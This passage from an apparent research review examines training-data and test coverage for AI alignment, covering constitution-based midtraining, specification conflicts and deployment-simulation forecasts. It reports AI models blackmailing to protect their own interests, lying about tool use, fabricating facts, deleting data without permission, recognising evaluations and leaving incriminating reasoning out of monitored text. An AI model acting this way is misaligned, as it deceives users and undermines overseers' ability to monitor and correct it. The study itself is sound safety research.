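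The unrevised answers in the last row barely helped, even though Claude had already been instructed to follow the constitution when it wrote them. A measure based only on prompts would give them the same score as the rewritten answers.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. This fits the results, but rewriting an answer can also improve the advice itself, its tone and its level of detail, and no experiment changed only the reasons. The advice data were also closer to the tests than they appear from their prompts. To create the data, the researchers gave Claude a summary of the problem (a model willing to take extreme action to advance its own interests) and asked which principles in the constitution were relevant. The data therefore covered principles chosen with this failure in mind, and a developer who has not noticed a failure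 cannot choose principles this way.

### Documents, stories and unused tools

The model trains on constitutional documents before it learns the chat format. To make the documents varied, Claude first listed about a hundred types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, then divided them into several thousand subtypes and wrote several documents for each. Most of the documents focus on a small part of the constitution, and some are neutral or critical of it. A second copy of Claude then reviewed and rewrote each document.

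The fictional stories often describe the AI character's thoughts as well as its actions. They do not target blackmail, and many are about ordinary difficult conversations. In an early experiment, 14 million tokens of stories significantly reduced misaligned behaviour. A much larger collection of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. These figures cover only the blackmail test and models with light chat training, so they are not comparable with the 22% in the table.

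When the researchers turned the documents into questions from a user and answers from the assistant, the model retained less of the constitution. The researchers suggest that models learn facts mainly from ordinary text, and that from chat data they learn mainly how to respond. Kutasov and colleagues do not know which features of the stories are necessary, and think that any set of stories about kind and ethical AI might work.

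A model might also learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Among the experimental models, those that remembered it better also blackmailed less. The link between recall and behaviour is incomplete, however, as the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. This difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

A third intervention changed the context of existing training tasks. The researchers took chat environments with harmful requests, added descriptions of tools that were never useful for those requests, and made the system prompts more varied. Misbehaviour in the three tests fell somewhat faster during training than with the plain chats. The effect was small, and because the tools and system prompts changed together, it is unclear how much the tools contributed. But since the users' messages were identical in both versions,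 the result is a reason to include the whole context when measuring prompt coverage.

### Results on held-out assessments

The three tests cannot show whether a model improved in general or only in situations like those tested. To check this, Kutasov and colleagues used an automated alignment assessment that covers a wider range of failures. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of models trained on 30 million or 85 million tokens of near-copies.

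Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on near-copies of the blackmail test and reached a blackmail rate near zero. Claude Opus 4.5 did not train on them, yet it misbehaved much less often than Sonnet 4.5 in situations far from that training. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

To find out whether the benefits last, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller model and gave them all the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness. One had only general fine-tuning, and the other three had first been trained on constitutional documents. The benefits of the documents persisted throughout the reinforcement learning, on the tests and on a short version of the alignment assessment.

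In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in fields the training had not covered, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This also supports the idea that good behaviour can spread beyond the training situations, although here the model practised the behaviour instead of reading about it.

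### A stress test with invented rules

Alignment midtraining means training a model on documents about intended behaviour, between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines when it fails. Its main setting is an invented world in which the model assigns crews to trading voyages. The researchers trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who always pick the cheapest crew. The charter gives each voyage to the qualified crew that has had the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for ties.

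In the first experiment, the models then trained on 8,192 example assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples were compatible with either motive. The test used cases where the two choices differed. The table shows the results for GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, after training on 190 million tokens of documents.

| Documents | Follows the documents after ambiguous examples | Follows them after 2% of examples conflict |
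|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

The documents' many descriptions determined the model's motive when nothing else did, but 164 conflicting demonstrations were enough to override them. The other 8,028 examples did not offset the 164, because they fit both motives equally well. Only the 164 showed what to do when the charter and the price disagree, which is what the test measured. Real training data may well contain a few such examples, for instance where a labeller made a mistake or a flawed reward favoured a shortcut.

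As with conditional misalignment, ordinary chat tests failed to detect the large change in behaviour. The charter-trained models described and endorsed the charter about equally often with and without the conflicting examples.

A second experiment tested clause coverage directly. The documents covered all seven of the charter's clauses, but the example assignments required only five. This time every example followed the charter. The models learned the five demonstrated clauses fully, even with unrelated documents in place of the charter documents. On the other two clauses, the charter documents raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for Gemma 3 27B. The gains were smaller when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of these two clauses with general descriptions.

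Baines and colleagues found an even less favourable result with "Python 4", an invented programming language with eight unusual rules. The models read about all eight rules and then trained on examples that used four. As they trained on these examples, they followed the other four less and less often.

The effect of the charter documents also depended on the type of training that followed. In a Gemma 4 model that trained on ambiguous example assignments, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points compared with unrelated documents. With reinforcement learning on the same kind of task and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheaper crew.

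Most of these results come from a single training run per condition. Baines and colleagues also acknowledge that their setting is simple and that AI companies may have better methods than the public ones they used.

### Why the findings differ

A third experiment, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), helps compare the two. It used three copies of a model similar to o4-mini. One trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another on the same number about AI systems that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then learned to reason through reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

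The three models ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. But the good and bad documents had similar effects on most chat tests, and the averages on agentic tests did not differ significantly.

| | Kutasov and colleagues | Baines and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude models | Open models, mostly 12 to 110 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini |
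| Documents about | Claude's constitution, well-behaved AI | Invented rules and motives | AI behaving well or badly |
| Later training | Chat data, then rewards for harmlessness | Examples or rewards for the task, some conflicting | Rewards for reasoning tasks |
| Effect of the documents | Large, and persisted | Large with ambiguous examples, weak with conflict | Faded in tests unlike the documents |

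OpenAI's experiment is a problem for a simple version of the fallback hypothesis. These models had no safety training, so they should have fallen back on what they had read, and the model that read about badly behaved AI should have been clearly worse across the tests. On the blackmail test, documents about well-behaved AI did reduce blackmail more than documents about badly behaved AI, as the hypothesis predicts. But even the documents about badly behaved AI led to less blackmail than no documents. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI misbehaviour may make the issue more salient to the model, however the stories end.

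The results may differ because documents have a lasting effect mainly when later training supports them. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, which reinforced what the documents described. OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, which did not reinforce the documents. In the first charter experiment, the documents lost much of their influence once a few of the later examples contradicted them. Support from later training is not always enough, however. In the second charter experiment, every example followed the charter, yet the models still applied the two clauses that no example demonstrated unreliably.

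How well a model learns a principle from documents may also depend on the kind of principle. Pretraining data contain many discussions of why blackmail is wrong, so documents about a constitution can build on what the model already knows. Neither ordinary text nor the charter's other clauses indicate which crew should get a voyage when two are tied. For the company, a clause on honesty is like the blackmail case, while a rule that foreign transfers above a certain amount need a second approval is like the tie between crews. The results of Baines and colleagues suggest writing demonstrations for the transfer rule instead of relying on a description of it. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so both explanations remain tentative.

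### Tests based on clauses

Even a model that has learned a constitution perfectly will lack guidance where the text has gaps or contradictions. Much of the research on these flaws uses OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test set of 596 prompts for 225 clauses, which covers every part of the specification that concerns text-only conversations. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The set averages fewer than three prompts per clause, and Guo and Wolfe call the result a "low-resolution view". The prompts are simple everyday requests, and the scores do not reflect how important or common each situation is. An earlier audit, *SpecEval* (2025), checked 16 models against each statement in developers' published rules and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's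 average adherence to Claude's constitution was 84%.

Clause coverage also depends on how clauses are counted. OpenAI marks many principles in the Model Spec with short codes. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) found 279 principles with codes in the August 2026 version and another 126 without. A test suite with a prompt for every code could therefore appear complete while missing almost a third of the 405 principles.

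### Gaps and conflicts in the text

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring situation coverage in real use. The researchers had five open models judge whether the responses in 1,000 WildChat conversations complied with each of 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For two of these, including one about equal treatment and protection from discrimination, this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

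Unanimity among five judges is a strict standard. If each judge independently gave the less common verdict 15% of the time, they would fall short of unanimity in 56% of conversations. Some of the disagreement may also arise because a rule about discrimination has little to do with most requests. He et al. found that the judges agreed more when they were all told to interpret the rule in the same way, such as narrowly. A developer can therefore reduce the ambiguity without rewriting the rules.

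A random sample of conversations contains few hard dilemmas. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) therefore generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two values. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph without caveats promising that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Twelve models from four companies responded, and their answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

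Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five failed together in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, and in 5.1% of those where the models disagreed strongly. They reason that if very different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer can satisfy them. In some scenarios, for example, helping conflicts with a safety rule, while refusing conflicts with a rule to assume good intentions. But models from one company can also share a fault in their training, so a failure by all five does not prove a fault in the Spec. The three AI judges of compliance agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

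The scenarios also revealed rules that are not specific enough. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered nothing, but the judges found all the answers compliant because the rules specified what to avoid and not how much help to give.

Xie and colleagues looked for conflicts in the text of the Model Spec itself, which avoids confusing a flawed specification with a flawed model. They converted each principle into a condition and a required behaviour, then grouped related principles with the same level of authority, since the Spec already gives priority to higher levels. An AI verifier had to describe a situation in which two principles apply and explain why no response satisfies both, given the text's exceptions and examples. It reported 13 conflicts,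 and two human reviewers confirmed five.

In one confirmed conflict, a program requests only a translation of the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". Under one principle the model should translate without comment, and under another it should point out the false premise. A second confirmed conflict arises when a local law requires the model to omit something and also forbids it to mention the omission.

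At least one of the five is doubtful. In it, a mother describes putting a child at risk and asks for reassurance that she isn't a bad mother. One principle permits polite reassurance and another forbids flattery, but a model that withholds the reassurance complies with both, because the first principle doesn't require it.

The method searches only for conflicts between pairs of principles, not for situations that no principle addresses, and nobody knows how many conflicts it missed. The number of conflicts is also a poor guide to situation coverage, because a conflict about translation could affect thousands of automated requests a day, while the one about local law might almost never arise. To measure situation coverage, a developer would have to ask careful readers to apply the whole specification to a random sample of real requests, and record how often the readers agree on what it requires.

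## Replaying real conversations to test a model before release

A log of past conversations contains each kind of request as often as users sent it. A developer can test a new model by giving it the start of each logged conversation and checking what it writes next. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this method, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the details.

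Deployment simulation covers deployment with tests and does not measure how well the training data cover it.

### The five steps

The method involves a candidate model X and an earlier model Y that people already use.

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which gives a "prefix", and delete the rest.
2. Have X write the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
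3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind, old and new, and calculate the share of replies that show it. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with X and compare the results.

The model being tested writes only one reply per conversation. Any earlier replies come from the model in the original conversation, and no user responds to the new reply, so the method would miss a problem that builds up over several of the tested model's replies. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

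The replayed prefixes have the same distribution as the traffic they come from, so the density ratio between that traffic and the test is 1. According to Williams and colleagues, this largely reduces the coverage problem to replaying enough conversations and detecting the misbehaviour in them. Coverage can also fall short if future traffic differs from the logged traffic.

### Forecasts for the GPT-5 series

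Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, using the reasoning versions of four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). GPT-5 was the starting point, so there were three releases to forecast. The sample excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files, the coding agent Codex and requests through OpenAI's API, so the results apply mainly to ordinary chat.

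The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine include inventing a tool's output, presenting guesses as certain, and "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. GPT-5 graded both the replayed and the real replies, so close agreement between forecast and outcome shows that the simulation resembled real use, but not that GPT-5 caught every failure.

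The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumed that each rate would stay the same as in the previous release. The other used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that earlier models had answered badly. The researchers converted failure rates on these prompts into forecasts for real use by fitting a line to data from earlier releases. The prompts cover nine of the 20 kinds.

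The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts in March 2026, before release, and replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. They first looked at the outcomes on 21 April, so they completed the final forecasts after release but before seeing the outcomes.

### How accurate the forecasts were

When the rate of a kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the hard prompts. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where none of the four models failed any prompt. This shows a weakness of fixed tests, which cannot distinguish between models that all pass. Without extremism, the simulation's lead narrows to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10.

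The 92% also depends on hindsight, because nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot. A developer can only look for cases where the simulation predicts a large change. Based on the published rates, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of those 12.

Across all 60 combinations of release and misbehaviour, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation comes from stable differences between kinds of misbehaviour, since fabricated facts are always common and extremism always rare. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation with actual rates of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

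The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The main registered test scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the observed counts. The simulation did no better overall than assuming the previous release's rates would stay the same (p = 0.66). Its forecasts were closer to the observed rates for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less, where the previous rates were already close.

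A few kinds of misbehaviour largely determine the overall score. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but its poor forecast for fabricated facts almost exactly offset this gain in the score. The largest relative error was for calculator hacking, which the simulation forecast at 1.7 per 100,000, below GPT-5.2's rate. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast and more than triple GPT-5.2's rate.

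The simulation did better than the hard prompts on six of nine kinds (p = 0.047), down from eight of nine before Williams and colleagues corrected two errors in their data. They do not treat this result as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

The forecasts were too low for eight of the 11 kinds of harmful content. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer might release a model that it would otherwise have held back. OpenAI reports that the median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 might produce a forecast of 15 or 6.7.

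### Prefix shift and environment mismatch

A forecast can be wrong because users have different conversations with the new model, or because the replay differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release.

| Error | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Prefix error | GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 replayed on its own |
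| Environment error | GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations, against its real replies |
| Total error | GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against its real replies |

The ratios multiply, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Prefix shift can therefore explain a factor of at most 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, which leaves a factor of at least 8 for the environment.

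Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replayed replies with different software from the real product's, which they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search or a file may return something different months later. Calculator hacking involves the browser tool, so it was plausibly especially sensitive to such differences.

The prefix error was small partly because the two models were consecutive releases of the same product, only a few months apart, so the result does not show that prompt distribution shift is harmless in general. In the LENS experiments on shifts in WildChat described earlier, models trained on one group of users did much worse on others. However, those experiments changed the training data, whereas here only the test prompts changed.

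More recent prefixes might reduce the prefix error further. Rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within a release than between consecutive releases. Changes to the system prompt may have caused some of this variation.

### New misbehaviour and recognisable tests

Support for the third step, the search for new misbehaviour, comes from one real case. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated replies would have detected it before release. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

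For GPT-5.4, researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They conclude that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, a rate that would produce about 20 cases in the sample. They assume that the search finds any behaviour that appears at least ten times, so the limit does not hold for subtle behaviour that the search overlooks.

Replayed conversations are also hard for a model to recognise as tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so the test may not represent deployment even if its subject matter does. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of conventional tests. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned how it would be graded or monitored in 0.12% of real conversations,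 0.08% of replayed ones and 62% to 76% of conventional alignment tests.

### Simulated tools

The outcome of an agent's action depends on files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the very harm that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore have a second language model write the result that each tool call would have produced. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex trajectories from OpenAI's own staff and gave the tool simulator four aids:

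- the original trajectory, so that an identical call can receive the recorded result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands;
- a database of tool calls and results from other conversations;
- read-only access to network services.

In the realism test, a judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the beginning of a conversation with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

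The test shows only that this judge could not tell the endings apart. The judge, GPT-5.4, also simulated the tools, so it may have overlooked its own mistakes. A more direct check is to compare simulated rates of misbehaviour with known real rates. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own traffic, the simulated rates were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones.

The original trajectory is less useful to the simulator when the new model takes a different path, and least useful when the model does something its predecessor never did. This limits trajectory coverage where it matters most. Suppose the company's log in the running example shows how the bank responded to a single payment. If the new assistant sends a second payment while the first is pending, the log doesn't show whether the bank would block it, so the simulator's answer would be a guess.

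### Use in later releases

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety testing, with each major model. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) presents replaying conversations as a pilot, used mainly to check for serious deterioration. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still calls the method experimental, with "sometimes significant biases", but describes extending it to OpenAI's internal coding traffic.

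By July, OpenAI had changed how it made the comparison. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it replayed the same ChatGPT conversations with both GPT-5.5 and the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and compared the two simulations, which cancels any bias that affects both equally. The median environment error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour in chat.

The simulation of coding work indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take "severity 3" actions more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission. Monitoring of real internal use found increases of similar size. This is encouraging, but the simulation did not rely only on the old model's traffic, because some of the prefixes came from internal use of an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could not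 fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the software had changed too much in the meantime.

OpenAI later applied this method to agents, replaying 54,218 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, September 2026). An automated monitor flagged severity-3 behaviour in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

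The replay could still overstate Astra's improvement. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol, but this excludes only awareness that a model writes down. The monitor also relies on written reasoning, and according to the same card, Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, so some misbehaviour may have become harder to see rather than less common. The tool simulation was good but not perfect. A judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time.

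### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers do not have access to OpenAI's logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether they could use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead of those logs. They used recent OpenAI models to replay about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misaligned behavior with those in real use.

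Williams and colleagues report that predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replaying WildChat conversations triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 about as often as real use did, even though the conversations are older than the behaviour. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new behaviour if it does not depend on a new kind of request.

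Forecasts from WildChat were much less accurate for six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. They report errors "about 37× larger" than for the other kinds. That figure cannot be typical, because their average error for all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, which include these six, is 3.6 times. A few extreme errors probably account for most of the 37. Forecasts for the six were also significantly worse under a scoring rule that allows for chance variation in rare events. There is therefore good evidence of a difference, but its size is uncertain.

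Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's full reasoning, which can help a grader judge whether the model was deceptive. Williams and colleagues found that without this reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to test for serious misbehaviour, and the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. This may be because ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency that also affects serious cases, or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as overconfidence. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. Since two very different sets of prompts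 can produce nearly the same ranking, agreement between tests is not evidence that either covers the situations a deployed model will face.

### Rare failures

Even a perfectly representative sample provides little information about very rare events. If a failure occurs in a share p of replies, the chance that n independent replies contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. If a test of 100,000 independent replies finds no failures, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.003%.

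| Conversations replayed | Upper limit on the rate if no failure appears | Chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 10% |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 63% |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 95% |

With a limit of 0.003%, a service that sends 100 million replies a day could still have up to 3,000 failures a day. The limit assumes that the grader catches every failure, and it doubles if the grader catches only half. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it continues to use adversarial tests for rare but severe risks.

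Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could deliberately oversample conversations where failures are more likely, then correct for the oversampling. Suppose the company worries about double payments after the bank's system times out, which happens in 0.1% of its conversations. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten such cases. If the company instead replays 10,000 conversations with a time-out and sees no double payment, the failure rate in those conversations is below 0.03%. Multiplying that by their 0.1% share of traffic gives an overall limit of three in ten million conversations. Establishing the same limit by random sampling would take 10 million conversations.

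That limit applies only to double payments after a time-out. The sample contains no evidence about whether they also happen when a customer changes the amount halfway through. Oversampling works best when the developer knows which situations to check, and a random sample of the remaining conversations is still useful for finding failures nobody suspected.

### New abilities and new uses

More replays do not test a model on requests that are absent from the log. Users adapt to what a model can do, and their requests can also change after a new tool, a product change or a news event. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their forecasts as conditional on the sampled traffic and warn that their results do not show robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do.

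Suppose the company releases the first version of its assistant that can transfer money. Its old log contains only billing, writing and medical requests, so a replay could forecast failures accurately for those but not for transfers. If transfers then make up 10% of requests and the assistant mishandles 5% of them, the forecast will miss 500 failures per 100,000 requests. Replaying ten times as many old conversations would not change this. The company would have to write transfer tests by hand for this release, and could replay real transfer requests only before the next one.

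## What an uncovered region implies for trust

A developer who finds a gap in coverage has to decide how much less to trust the model because of it. One argument concludes that the model deserves no trust there at all:

1. Training and test data provide little evidence about situations they do not contain.
2. Trust in a model should rest on evidence.
3. So nobody should trust a model in situations its data do not contain.

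### Evidence from outside the gap

A model can sometimes behave well in situations its training data doesn't cover. Training Claude on advice about users' ethical dilemmas improved its behaviour in agentic tests that looked nothing like the advice. A model with the right structure can also extrapolate. For example, one learner used a weighted sum of features, which let it value money transfers without any transfer examples.

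Both examples depend on something the distant data could not establish. The researchers know the advice worked because they ran the agentic tests, and the weighted sum is an assumption. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why some assumption is unavoidable. An agent has two actions it has never tried, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes them, so no learning method can guarantee a good choice.

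Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", meaning that knowledge carries over between similar situations and becomes less reliable as similarity decreases. This is plausible, but it requires a measure of similarity, and the obvious measure can mislead, as it would have in the blackmail experiments.

A developer can measure how well a model generalises by deliberately leaving some kinds of request out of the training data. Suppose it trains 20 versions of its assistant, each without a different kind of request, and 19 of them still behave well on the missing kind. This is some evidence that the assistant will behave well on a 21st kind that the data lack. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because the developer chose the 20 kinds from those it already knew about, and a kind that nobody thought of may be unusual in other ways too.

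### What a lack of evidence implies

Even where the first premise holds, the conclusion does not quite follow. Kaur treats a test result as evidence that changes the odds between two hypotheses. Suppose the company's assistant mishandles 1% of transfers if it is flawed and 0.5% if it is sound. A run of 520 transfer tests without a failure is about 14 times as likely if the assistant is sound, so it multiplies the odds that the assistant is sound by about 14. If the flaw has no effect on billing, billing tests do not change the odds.

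A gap in the tests therefore leaves trust at its earlier level, which may be fairly high if similar assistants have usually handled new kinds of request well. Whether it is high enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A bad poem in an unusual form does a customer little harm, but a mistake in sending money abroad may lose the customer a great deal. So the argument supports only a weaker conclusion, that good results elsewhere are not a reason to rely on a model in a gap where mistakes could do serious harm.

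### Failures inside coverage

A model can also be unsafe where coverage is good. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving system that learns by imitating people. Many drivers roll slowly past a stop sign where the law requires a full stop. Recordings of these drivers can cover stop signs thoroughly, but a system that imitates them perfectly will break the law.

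The second example is partly a coverage gap and partly a badly chosen objective. On a wide road, keeping slightly left or slightly right doesn't affect safety, but a system that predicts this choice more accurately gets a better training score. That system could also have a 50% chance of hitting an obstacle so rare that the collisions barely affect its average score, so the more dangerous system can appear better.

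Even in situations that preference data cover, bad labels can train a model to behave wrongly. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, note that labellers may lack expertise, get tired or disagree, and that models can learn shortcuts that earn a high estimated reward. If most of the company's labellers prefer a confident answer about a drug dose to a correct answer with a warning, more medical comparisons will make the assistant more consistently wrong. Similarly, a reward for completed payments favours an assistant that skips the check for duplicates, however many transfers the data contain.

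### Covered and uncovered traffic

Simple arithmetic shows how much a gap can matter. Let u be the share of deployment requests that the tests do not cover, and let p be the failure rate on the rest. The failure rate in the gap cannot exceed 100%, so

total failure rate ≤ (1 − u) · p + u.

Suppose a replay of 100,000 conversations found no failures, which puts p below 0.003%, and 2% of requests are of kinds the replay did not include. The table shows this starting point and three ways to improve on it.

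| Situation | Uncovered share | Limit on covered requests | Limit on uncovered requests | Overall limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 0.003% | 100% | 2.003% |
| Ten times as many replays | 2% | 0.0003% | 100% | 2.0003% |
| Half the gap covered | 1% | 0.003% | 100% | 1.003% |
| 300 tests in the gap, no failures | 2% | 0.003% | 1% | 0.023% |

Almost all of the starting limit comes from the gap. Replaying another 900,000 familiar conversations hardly changes the limit, whereas 300 tests in the gap reduce it by a factor of almost 90. Those 300 tests would have to be a random sample of what users ask in the gap. The last row combines two limits that each hold with 95% confidence, so together they hold with at least 90% confidence.

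The formula gives a worst case, not a forecast. If the failure rate on covered requests really is 0.003%, the gap causes more failures than the rest of the traffic only if the gap's failure rate exceeds about 0.15%. As with partial concentrability, the calculation does not guarantee anything about the gap.

If the company merges foreign and domestic transfers into one category, u falls to zero, but the 0.003% limit does not apply to the merged category because the tests contained only domestic transfers. For agents, u is the share of runs that enter an unfamiliar state at any point. If agents enter one at 0.01% of steps, u is 2% for 200-step runs.

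### Severity and deliberate misuse

A failure rate counts every mistake equally. Suppose a mistake costs the company $10 on average on a covered request and $5,000 on an uncovered one, such as a foreign transfer. Suppose also that 2% of requests are uncovered, and that the assistant mishandles 0.1% of these and 0.003% of covered requests. In 100,000 requests, it then makes about three mistakes on covered requests, which cost about $29 in total, and two on uncovered requests, which cost $10,000. The company should therefore rank gaps by their share of traffic multiplied by the cost of a mistake.

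For some harms, even a weighted average is misleading. Plaut and colleagues call an error a "catastrophe" if later good performance cannot make up for it, as with a car crash. Tests also provide the least evidence about harms that are both grave and rare. Kaur considers a developer who wants to show that a new model has halved the rate of some harm, and who can run at most 100,000 independent tests. If the original rate was below about 14 in a million, seeing no failures shifts the odds that the rate was halved by less than a factor of two. Kaur also audited eight test suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Nobody has measured the rates of most catastrophic harms, so it is unclear which are this rare.

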